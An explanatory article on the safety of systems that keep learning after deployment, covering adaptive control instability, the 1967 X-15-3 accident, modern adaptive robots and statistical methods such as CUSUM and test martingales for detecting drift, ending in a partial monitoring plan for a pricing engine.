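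A system that learns perfectly can still cause shortages if its reward is profit. Suppose a sale earns £1 and each unsold unit costs £3. The most profitable policy then meets all demand on only one day in four. That may be acceptable for pastries, but not for a medicine with a short shelf life. For the medicine, the reward would have to include the harm to patients, or the operator would have to set a minimum stock that the system cannot reduce. Amazon's finding that revenue did not fall would not reassure a hospital, since a shortage of a cheap but essential drug would hardly affect total revenue.

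No widely reported shortage of food or medicine has been traced to an ordering system that kept learning after deployment. In 2022 American parents struggled to find baby formula after Abbott closed a factory in Michigan. In 2023 US hospitals ran short of the cancer drug cisplatin after a major Indian manufacturer stopped production following a critical inspection. Production failures started both shortages, although nervous buyers may have made them worse by ordering extra.

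In 2001 Nike blamed new planning software for about $100 million in lost sales, after the software ordered too many of some trainers and too few of others. The supplier, i2, replied that Nike had not followed its advice on installing the system. Neither company blamed learning after deployment, so the case belongs under faulty installation.

Harm caused by a learning system could easily go unnoticed, because an order that is too small looks the same whether it came from a learned policy, a fixed formula or a manager. It is also unclear how many supply chains use systems that learn. Many firms have long used simple forecasts that update with each period's sales, and Chen and colleagues mention a major US retailer that based its stock targets on them. Long and colleagues write that firms have mostly used language models for narrow tasks such as forecasting. The bullwhip effect therefore already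 affects many firms, while the risks particular to agents that learn their own ordering policy have so far appeared mostly in simulations.

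## How can a robot that adapts in use become dangerous?

A robot can correct too strongly for information that arrives late, as ordering systems do in the bullwhip effect, but its swings take fractions of a second and move heavy parts. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s in adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust their own parameters while a machine is running. The main early application was the aircraft autopilot, because an aircraft responds very differently at different speeds and altitudes.

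### A controller that tunes itself

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace most later methods back to a simple rule from 1958, known as the MIT rule:

dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

- θ is the parameter that the controller adjusts, such as its gain, the number by which it multiplies a command.
- dθ/dt is how fast θ changes.
- e is the tracking error, the actual output minus the output the designer wanted.
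- ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if θ rose slightly.
- k is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation.

Suppose the robot arm on the packing line should grip a jar with 10 newtons of force, but its worn motor delivers only half the commanded force. With a gain of 1, the arm applies 5 newtons, so the error is −5. Each extra unit of gain would add 5 newtons. If k is 0.02 and the controller adjusts the gain once per grip, the gain rises by 0.02 × 5 × 5 = 0.5. The next two grips apply 7.5 and 8.75 newtons, and the force continues to approach 10.

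Suppose the same worn arm, again starting with a gain of 1, has to grip heavier jars with 20 newtons. It applies 10 newtons, so the rule raises the gain by 0.02 × 10 × 10 = 2. The next grip applies 30 newtons, so the rule lowers the gain by 2, back to 1. The arm keeps alternating between 10 and 30 newtons, dropping one jar and crushing the next. If the jars need 25 newtons, the swings grow with every grip.

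Scaling each adjustment to the size of the command would fix the problem in this example, but delay is harder to deal with. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can become unstable when the adjustment lags far enough behind the measured error.

### What a stability proof guarantees

In the 1960s engineers began to design adaptive controllers around a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be, much as energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. If the number can never rise, the system cannot keep getting further from where it should be.

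Take one joint of the arm, turning at speed x. Its speed changes at the rate ax + u, where u is the motor command and a is an unknown number that covers effects such as friction. The designer picks a reference speed, xₘ, that follows the commanded speed r smoothly, changing at the rate m(r − xₘ) for some positive m. The controller sets u = θx + mr. If θ had the ideal value θ* = −(a + m), the joint would behave exactly like the reference, but nobody knows a, so the controller has to adjust θ as it goes:

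dθ/dt = −γ × e × x

Here e is x − xₘ, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared error in the parameter:

V = e² + (θ − θ*)²/γ

The tracking error changes at the rate −me + (θ − θ*)x. When the designer works out how V changes, the terms containing the unknown θ* cancel, which is the reason for choosing this update rule. What remains is

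dV/dt = −2me²

V therefore never rises. If the joint starts with no tracking error and θ is wrong by 4, V starts at 16/γ, so the tracking error cannot exceed 4/√γ. That limit falls from 4 when γ is 1 to 0.4 when γ is 100, so on paper faster adaptation is safer.

The proof shows that the tracking error shrinks to zero, but not that θ reaches θ*. A joint that stands still gives the controller no data about friction, so θ can stay wrong indefinitely. θ converges to θ* only if the commands vary enough to reveal every unknown number, a condition called persistent excitation.

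The proof also assumes that the equation has the right form, with only its numbers unknown, and that some fixed setting of the controller can do the job. The designer must know which way the motor pushes, because with the wires reversed, every correction would increase the error. This version also requires measuring everything that affects the motion, while versions that use fewer measurements require the designer to know more about the machine's structure.

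### How the guarantee fails

In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that a machine can become unstable because of dynamics that the designer left out. Their simplified system responded to commands with a lag of one second, and no amount of corrective feedback could make it unstable. The full system had an additional lag of roughly an eighth of a second, which hardly affects slow movements but makes the system unstable when the feedback gain is above about 17.

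At about 2.6 cycles a second, the combined lags delay the output by half a cycle, so it moves in the opposite direction to the command. In simulations, a disturbance at that frequency made the adaptive controller's gains drift until the system became unstable. The stability proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed a machine without the second lag. A higher γ, which looked safer in the proof, would make the gains drift faster.

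Gains can also drift while a robot stands still. If the joint is at rest with a commanded speed of zero, the update becomes −γx², which is never positive, so sensor noise strengthens the feedback whether a reading is too high or too low. With γ at 1 and typical noise of 0.1, the feedback gain grows by 0.01 a second. If the joint became unstable at a gain of 17, it could get there from zero in less than half an hour.

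Quiet or repetitive work causes a similar problem when a controller estimates several numbers at once. Suppose the arm only ever lifts jars, and lifting takes 10 units of torque, 6 to support the jar's weight and 4 to overcome friction. Estimates of 2 for weight and 8 for friction would fit the data equally well, so noise can move the controller from one pair to the other without causing any error in lifting. Friction opposes motion, so lowering a jar takes 6 − 4 = 2 units of upward torque. A controller with the wrong estimates would apply 2 − 8 = −6 and drive the jar downwards. The pricing engine that never tried a second price had the same weakness, but the arm's mistake may go unnoticed until the arm hits something.

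In some adaptive controllers, the estimates drift until the feedback becomes unstable and the machine starts to shake. The shaking produces varied data, which correct the estimates, and the machine settles. Engineers call this bursting. It is hard to catch in a short test because the machine can work normally for a long time between bursts.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two broad remedies, keeping the commands varied or changing the update rule. A changed rule can, for example, ignore errors smaller than the sensor noise, or slowly pull each parameter back towards a default value. The designer can then no longer guarantee zero error, only an error within a bound that depends on the size of the disturbances. Varied commands carry the same risks as exploration in reinforcement learning. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the ideal controller as one that balances probing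 and caution.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the tail surfaces to steer. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controllers, but the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive one called the MH-96. The Air Force ordered the MH-96 in 1959, before engineers had worked out stability proofs for adaptive controllers.

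NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised each gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, a sign that the system was close to instability, and then kept the trembling below a preset size. This is online learning only in a very limited sense, because the controller adjusted a few gains from live data and built no lasting model of the aircraft.

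The design did not require accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics, and it damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry than the conventional controllers did. Pilots rated it better than those controllers for flight outside the atmosphere and about equal to them elsewhere.

However, trembling was an unreliable guide to stability. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could also shake the surfaces, which lowered the gain when the aircraft needed it. During re-entry, slack in the control linkage hid small movements, so the gain stayed at its maximum while the thickening air made the tail surfaces more powerful.

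A large command from the pilot could saturate the electronics and hide the trembling completely. The controller then raised the gain further, until the surfaces were swinging as fast as their actuators could move them. On two flights, the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all their available movement.

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what happened:

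| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the computer and instruments |
| 1 min 27 s | He switches his main attitude display to a different mode |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins rocking the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
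| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He takes direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin in a steep inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The adaptive controller was therefore the immediate physical cause of the break-up, though it did not start the emergency. Adams had already recovered from the spin when the oscillation began. He died in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

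Barshi and colleagues trace the emergency to the arcing motor, which NASA had not tested for high altitude. According to NASA (2015), the experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and engineers assumed it would be safe at any height. The attitude display used the same needles for two purposes and did not show clearly which mode it was in. Adams's movements of the left-hand stick suggest he was reading the display as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers had signs of a malfunction from the first minute but kept telling him the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted the mission.

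Adams was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took over with the left-hand stick, but he apparently forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. An off switch was a poor safeguard once the oscillation had started. The aircraft had 17 seconds left, and Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) report in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the violent accelerations incapacitated him.

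*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this accident as the only one in aerospace flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident in 65 flights is too little data to compare the safety of the adaptive MH-96 with that of the conventional controllers.

NASA later chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional controller does most of the steering, while an adaptive part raises the gain if the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it if unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. Jeb Orr, who worked on the accident review, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the X-15's oscillation. His team understood the oscillation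 by using an older pencil-and-paper method that predicts when a system will oscillate.

### What modern robots change in use

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes how hard lessons about trading stability for performance led researchers towards adaptive systems that they could prove stable. Neural networks have made such proofs harder again. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that few results exist for controllers based on reinforcement learning, and that those results need extra assumptions. How much a proof or a test can cover depends on which parts of the robot change after release:

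| Method | What changes in use | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | An estimate of the ground, load and wear | All network weights |
| Neural-Fly | A few numbers that scale the network's output | The network's weights |
| DayDreamer | The weights of the whole controller | The learning method and reward |
| Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 | Nothing until the company retrains the model | All weights between versions |

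Rapid Motor Adaptation, published in 2021, controls a four-legged robot. Its designers trained one network in simulation to make the robot walk, using a short code that summarised conditions such as friction and load. They trained a second network to estimate that code from the robot's last half-second of movement. On the real robot, both networks stayed frozen and only the estimate changed, so the robot adapts only through a very short memory.

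In the designers' trials, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail and in 80 per cent on piles of cement and pebbles. It also carried a load equal to its own weight. Test results from before release still hold for such a system, because it always responds in the same way to the same half-second of movement. The danger comes from conditions that the simulator never included. If a person leans on the robot, for example, the second network might produce the code for a heavy load, and the robot could push back.

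Neural-Fly, a 2022 drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, is closer to classical adaptive control. Its designers used 12 minutes of flight data to train a network that turns the drone's motion into a set of basic force patterns. In flight, the controller updates only the weight given to each pattern:

estimated wind force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The φs are the fixed patterns from the network, and the a's are the numbers that change. Because the a's enter the formula in a simple way, the designers could prove that the tracking error shrinks quickly to within a limit. The limit is larger when the patterns fit the real forces poorly or the wind changes quickly.

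In a wind tunnel, the drone flew in winds of up to 12.1 metres a second, about twice the strongest wind in its training data. Its tracking errors were 2.5 to 4 times smaller than those of comparable adaptive controllers without a neural network. The proof limits how large the error can be when its assumptions hold, but a drone flying close to a wall could still crash within that limit.

DayDreamer, also from 2022, let robots learn in the real world by training a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. The robot learned its whole controller online, and no proof like Neural-Fly's covered what it might do during that hour.

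In November 2025, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence published π*0.6, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The company first trained it on demonstrations, then let robots attempt tasks while people stepped in to correct mistakes. A second model estimated how close each attempt was to success, and the company retrained π*0.6 to favour actions that brought the robot closer.

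The company reports that this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and cut failures by about half. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These are the developer's own results on a few tasks. The company collected experience in batches and retrained between them, so this was scheduled retraining, not online learning. People also had to label successes and reset the scene.

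The scoring rewarded finishing quickly and penalised failure. A fast attempt that passed close to someone's hand could therefore score better than a slower, cautious one unless a person marked it as a failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about learned predictions: a model can retain everything it needs to predict success at a task and still lose information that separates a safe action from a dangerous one, such as the position of an obstacle that has gone out of view.

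### Exploration, wear and shared updates

Exploration can also put people at risk. Suppose an arm normally moves at 0.5 metres a second near workers, and anything above 0.8 could injure someone. To find faster movements, the arm varies its speed at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. About one movement in 740 exceeds 0.8 metres a second, which is roughly four in an eight-hour shift if the arm moves every ten seconds. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on where people are standing. A separate speed limiter can block those movements, as long as the arm cannot learn to change it.

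Adaptation can also hide worn parts. In the earlier gripper example, the motor has lost half its strength and the controller has doubled its gain to compensate, so the jars arrive intact and nobody notices the wear. If the electronics can supply at most 2.5 times the normal command, grips stay normal until the motor has lost 60 per cent of its strength, then weaken. A controller with a fixed gain would have dropped jars much earlier and prompted a repair.

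The repair also creates a hazard, because the learned gain is still 2 after a technician fits a new motor. The first grip therefore applies 20 newtons instead of 10. With the adaptation speed used earlier, the rule then cuts the gain to zero, the arm drops the next jar, and the gain returns to 2. That speed suited the worn motor but is too fast for the new one. Resetting the learned gain after every repair would avoid this, as long as the technician knows it needs resetting.

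The X-15 provides evidence that adaptation can mask faults. NASA found that pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the controller adjusted its gain to compensate. The controller also cancelled the changes in handling that pilots normally use to sense that the landing gear is down or the aircraft is slowing, and pilots were uncomfortable about losing those cues.

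Sharing what robots learn spreads both benefits and errors. A fleet of 500 arms handles as many jars in a day as one arm does in 500 days, so it encounters rare jars sooner. But suppose one nightly update in 100 is harmful. If each arm learns separately, about five arms go wrong on an average night, and a supervisor can compare them with the other 495. If all the arms receive the same update, all 500 go wrong on about one night in 100 and none do on the other nights. The average number of faulty arms is the same, but a harmful shared update can stop the whole factory and leaves no healthy arm for comparison.

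Robotaxis that run the same software can share a weakness, although the known cases do not involve learning in use. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. Every car running that version had the same weakness, but the company could correct them all with one update. Correcting them would have been much slower if each car had learned its own way of driving.

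Retraining on fleet data can spread errors, and Wang and colleagues warn that mistakes in a robot's observations or predictions can also persist through updates. An unrecorded near miss with a person, for instance, would enter the training data as an ordinary success. The same updates can make a robot lose emergency behaviour it rarely uses, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

### The record of injuries

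The X-15 crash is the clearest documented case of a death in which a self-adjusting controller played a part. Up to the end of 2025, no widely reported injury to a worker or bystander had been traced to a robot's learning in use. The record for 2026 is less settled because accident investigations can take a year or more.

Robots not known to learn during use have killed people. A count of US death records found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017, mostly involving stationary robots. In November 2023 an industrial robot in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it, reportedly because it failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the robot had changed its own behaviour.

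Two events in 2025 drew attention to the strength of humanoid robots. A widely shared video showed a Unitree H1 thrashing while it hung from a tether. Its operator said the robot had been running a full-body control policy with its feet off the ground, which suggests the policy was used outside its training conditions. In November, a former head of product safety at Figure, an American robot maker, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots could fracture a human skull and that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure disputed his claims, which concern force and safety management, not learning after deployment.

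This record is only weak evidence that learning in use is safe, because there may be few deployed robots that do it. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted more than 4.6 million industrial robots at work in 2024 but did not record how many change their own parameters. Most industrial arms have traditionally repeated programmed movements, sometimes with narrow adjustments for load or position. The more ambitious methods have mostly appeared in research trials or, like π*0.6, keep their weights fixed between versions.

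Accident reports may also omit learning as a cause. An investigator can measure how hard a robot arm struck someone, but would need the controller's parameters from the time of the accident and the weeks before it to tell whether the arm had learned to move that way. If the robot has kept updating since the accident, those parameters may no longer exist.

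## How can operators tell that a learning system has drifted?

An operator that saves every version of a learning system can work out after an accident what the system had learned. To notice a harmful change earlier, the operator has to keep comparing the live system with the approved version. This is harder than monitoring a frozen system, because a learning system is meant to change and a difference is not necessarily a fault.

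### What to watch, and what each signal misses

Suppose a pricing engine charged an average of £20 for a lamp in the month after its approval and now charges £21.50. If the shop kept a frozen copy of the approved engine, it can run both versions on today's inputs. If the frozen copy would charge £20.90, about 90p of the rise comes from changed inputs and about 60p from learning. The split is approximate because the live engine's earlier prices affected the sales and stock figures that both versions now receive. The shop can avoid that problem by testing both versions on stored old inputs, but the result then covers only the situations in those inputs.

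| Signal | When it is available | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A rival opens, and the same customers stop paying £22 |
| Parameters | At once | The world changes before the engine has learned anything from it |
| Decisions | At once | The price stays at £22 after £22 has become too high |
| Outcomes | After days or months | A wrong price produces exactly the sales that the engine predicted |
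| Agreement with a frozen copy | At once | Both versions make the same mistake |

Operators often monitor inputs because outcomes arrive late or not at all. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that detecting a change in the inputs does not show how it affects the model. The same change can also have two different causes. If the share of students in a shop's customer records doubles, students may have moved into the area, or a software fault may be counting each student twice. Leest and colleagues recreate each kind of change in older data with known outcomes to estimate how the model performs. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

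A system's parameters can reveal a problem that doesn't show in its outcomes. If a robot arm doubles its gain to compensate for a worn motor, the jars still arrive intact, but the higher gain shows that something has changed. Changes in the weights of a large neural network are harder to interpret, because thousands of weights can change without affecting any decision, while a tiny change can reverse a decision between two nearly equal options. If a system adapts by storing notes in memory, the operator has to track those notes instead.

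When outcomes are unavailable, an operator can estimate accuracy from a substitute, such as the model's confidence. Goodman and colleagues could not assume that a deployed image classifier would receive correct labels, so they combined several measures of confidence and of similarity to the training images. In their trial with slowly changing images, confidence fell along with accuracy, and the monitor flagged versions that had adapted too slowly. Their design also includes a fixed test set to detect the loss of old skills. Because a model can become confident in wrong answers, an operator should regularly check the substitute against some true outcomes.

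Ordinary computer monitoring does little to reveal drift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) notes that predictions can get worse while processor and memory use look normal.

### The cumulative-sum test

A price that is slightly high on one day means little, but a price that is slightly high on most days for two weeks probably reflects a real change. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these small differences. It keeps one total for rises and one for falls:

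C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

- yᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which observation i exceeds the normal average.
- k is the allowance, which the test subtracts every time so that ordinary variation does not build up.
- h is the threshold. The test raises an alarm when either total exceeds it.

Suppose the normal average is £20 and the standard deviation is 50p, with k at 0.5 and h at 5. Prices of £20.60, £20.15 and £20.90 are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average. The upper total goes from 0 to 0.7, then to 0.5, then to 1.8. If prices stay about this high, the total will pass 5 within a couple of weeks.

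Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance at half the shift that the operator most wants to catch, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, compares this CUSUM with a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever a single observation is more than three standard deviations from average:

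| Shift in the average | Observations until a CUSUM alarm | Observations until an alarm under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for very large ones, so operators often run both.

These averages count observations, so the time they represent depends on how often the system acts. A shop that checks its prices once a day would detect a shift of one standard deviation after about ten days and have a false alarm about every 15 months. A trading algorithm that makes 1,000 decisions a second would detect the same shift in a hundredth of a second but raise a false alarm about every half second. Staff could not investigate that many alarms and would soon switch the alarm off.

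A higher threshold solves most of this problem. With an allowance of 0.5, raising the threshold by one unit multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly 2.7 but adds only about two observations to the time it takes to detect a shift of one standard deviation. At a threshold of 16, the trading algorithm would have about one false alarm every eight hours and would still detect the shift in about 0.03 seconds. An operator should therefore set the threshold according to how many false alarms its staff can investigate, then check whether the resulting delay is acceptable. It usually will be for a fast system, although the first response to an alarm has to be automatic.

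The waiting time before a false alarm varies widely, as SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, emphasises. If the average wait is 465 days, about one shop in five would have its first false alarm within 100 days.

The figures also hold only if the operator knows the true average and standard deviation, and if each observation is independent of the last. Prices often are not independent, because an engine that charges a high price today will probably charge a high price tomorrow. Runs of high prices then occur by chance more often and cause more false alarms. An operator can allow for this by replaying several months of normal records and choosing a threshold that would have produced few alarms.

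### A test that an operator can check continuously

Many statistical tests are designed for a single use. If a shop runs a new test every day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Other tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life, however often the operator checks the result.

The test starts with an imaginary £1. Each morning, before the engine sets its price, the shop bets half of its money that the price will be above the median from the approved period. If it is, the money grows by half, and if not, it falls by half. As long as the engine has not changed, both results are equally likely and the bet is fair. Statisticians call this running total a test martingale.

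The shop raises an alarm if the total reaches £1/a, where a is the largest chance of ever raising a false alarm that it will accept. For a 1 per cent chance, the total has to reach £100. Fair bets can't turn £1 into £100 more than 1 per cent of the time, because a gambler who stopped at £100 would then make money on average.

Suppose the engine's average price rises by one standard deviation on the first day. If prices are normally distributed, about 84 per cent of them will be above the old median, and the total will usually take about 20 days to reach £100. The CUSUM takes about half as long, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, while this test has a 99 per cent chance of never raising one.

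The simple bet is slow to detect a late change because the shop typically loses money while it waits. One win and one loss leave it with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent, of its money, so after 100 uneventful days it would typically have less than a ten-thousandth of a penny. It would then take about 82 days to detect the same rise in price. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) identifies a related weakness in a common betting method, which tries to match the best constant bet in hindsight. Holding back some of the starting money for later bets reduces the delay. If the shop had set aside a tenth of a penny and started betting with it on the day of the change, it would detect the rise in about 50 days.

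### Detecting harmful change

A change in prices can be an improvement. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore monitor a model's errors directly. Their method raises an alarm when

L > U₀ + ε

Here L is a cautious low estimate of the model's average error since deployment, U₀ is a cautious high estimate of its error under normal conditions, and ε is the extra error the operator will tolerate. The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit the operator sets.

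It is difficult to get enough true answers to estimate a system's error. Zhang and colleagues collect a few true answers, use another model to judge the remaining cases, and then correct for that model's bias. Suppose the judging model marks 20 per cent of a shop's prices as mistakes. On the prices that a person also checked, the model marked 22 per cent as mistakes and the person marked 30 per cent. The model therefore undercounted mistakes by 8 percentage points on those prices, and adding this to the original 20 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 28 per cent.

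In the experiments, each time step supplied one case with a true answer and 15 without. The first experiment gradually added noise to images, and the model's error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true answers did so at about step 800. An earlier method from 2025 that used no true answers never raised an alarm. In the second experiment, a language model began to receive questions it could not answer. Its error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only the true answers did so at about step 530.

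The extra judgements therefore shortened the delay by about an eighth to a fifth. Better judges shortened it more. In the language-model test with adaptive weighting, the average time to an alarm was 509 steps with the weakest judge and 450 with the strongest. The tests used frozen models and simulated changes, and the default settings allowed a 25 per cent lifetime chance of a false alarm, which is high if an alarm would shut the system down.

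The method tracks the average error since deployment, so a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a model's normal error is 10 per cent, the operator tolerates 15 per cent, and the error suddenly rises to 30 per cent. After 100 normal days, the average takes 33 days to reach 15 per cent, even if the operator measures every error perfectly. After 300 normal days, it takes 100 days. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting decline. An operator can restart the average every month, but each restart is another chance for a false alarm.

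### Why learners are harder to monitor

Adapting to a change can hide it, and this also happens in monitors that learn from new data. Suppose a monitor ranks each day's price against all earlier prices. If a shop's pricing engine charges around £20 for 100 days and then moves to about £24, the first new price ranks above every earlier one. After another 100 days, half of the recorded prices are around £24, so another price at that level no longer looks unusual.

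Comparing every new observation with a fixed sample from the approved period avoids this. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that reusing one sample makes the comparisons depend on each other. For example, if the sample contained unusually low prices, every later price would look high. They calculate how likely each new observation's rank relative to the sample is, given the earlier ranks, which restores the limit on false alarms. They also prove that a fixed sample size limits how reliably any test of this general kind can detect a change. An operator should therefore collect a large sample before turning learning on, because later data cannot fully make up for a small one.

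Late outcomes are a bigger problem for a system that keeps learning than for a frozen one. If customers have 30 days to return a lamp, and the shop needs ten days of complete return figures to detect a problem, it would find the problem 40 days after it began. A system that updates every night would have gone through 40 versions by then, and the figures would describe versions the shop no longer uses. Storing a version number with every decision at least lets the shop identify which update started the problem.

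Interventions also change the data used to detect drift and train the engine. Suppose the engine proposes £26 for a lamp and a fixed limit reduces the price to £22. Sales look normal even though the engine's pricing has become worse. If the shop also records the sale under the proposed price, the engine will learn as if customers had paid £26. The shop should record both prices, train the engine only on the price customers paid, and track how often the limit applies.

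When operators restart a system after a repair, they can detect a failed repair sooner by starting both CUSUM totals at half the threshold instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

Comparing each version with last week's can miss a slow trend. Suppose the engine raises its price by 5p a week and daily prices have a standard deviation of 50p. The averages of two successive weeks typically differ by about 27p by chance, so an extra 5p is hard to notice, but after a year the price is £2.60 higher. A CUSUM that uses the approved version as its baseline would usually detect the trend within two months, but one whose baseline moves forward each week would probably never detect it.

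### Updating a safety case from live evidence

Monitoring data can also show which parts of a safety case still hold. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence in a claim into three parts that add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of results that support the claim and s is the number that count against it. More evidence of either kind reduces the uncertainty.

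One example is a detector that finds traffic cones for a self-driving car. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956 in the claim that it performs well enough. In simulated driving, a monitor checked ten camera frames at a time and recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the cones in a frame.

Suppose one of ten frames is a violation. If the operator added these ten results to the test results, belief would fall from 0.9558 to 0.9555, too little to notice. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some belief to disbelief after a violation. Belief then recovers slowly as the detector processes more frames without a violation. The penalty makes the safety case respond faster, but the result is no longer a probability in the usual sense, so an operator should treat it as a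 warning level.

The monitor could detect missed cones only because the simulator had a list of every cone. On a real road, the operator would need another way to check, such as a second sensor or a person reviewing video. Another problem with a learning system is that the 2,440 test results come from an earlier version of it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of old evidence when no new evidence arrives. For a learning system, it would make sense to reduce it after every update as well.

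A single score can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's operating conditions into situations and keep a separate estimate for each one. They tested an image detector on road scenes, where it found 65 per cent of the people overall:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
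| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The fog result comes from only 22 people, so it is better grounds for more tests or a ban on driving in fog than for a precise figure. A pricing engine's yearly average could hide a similar weakness, since it will look fine if the engine behaves sensibly on 360 ordinary days and badly in five emergencies.

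The method depends on correct labels for each situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some clear-weather results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation is roughly constant. That was reasonable for their frozen detector, but in a system that learns in use, the rates can change every night. An operator could start a new estimate after each major update, but would then hardly ever collect enough data on the rarest situations.

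*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes reopening a claim when a monitor finds that one of its assumptions has failed or when confidence drops below a set level. Each claim would also carry an estimate of the cost of replacing its evidence, to help engineers decide where to start. The group has built only the part that works before release. DNV's *AssuranceOps* similarly recommends reviewing the evidence after every data refresh or model update, though DNV has a commercial interest in AI assurance.

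There is little evidence yet on how well such methods work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and governing machine-learning systems. Many proposed a design or prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic operation.

### A monitoring plan for a pricing engine

Suppose an online shop sells 500 products, and its pricing engine learns from sales every night. The shop keeps a frozen copy of the approved engine and has recorded 90 days of normal behaviour. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real shop would set them from its own records.

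| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records that are incomplete or do not match a payment | 1% of a day's records | Data engineer | Keep that day's records out of learning until someone repairs them |
| Daily gap between the live price and the frozen copy's price, for each product | CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 9.5 | Pricing analyst | Pause learning for that product and find the cause within one working day |
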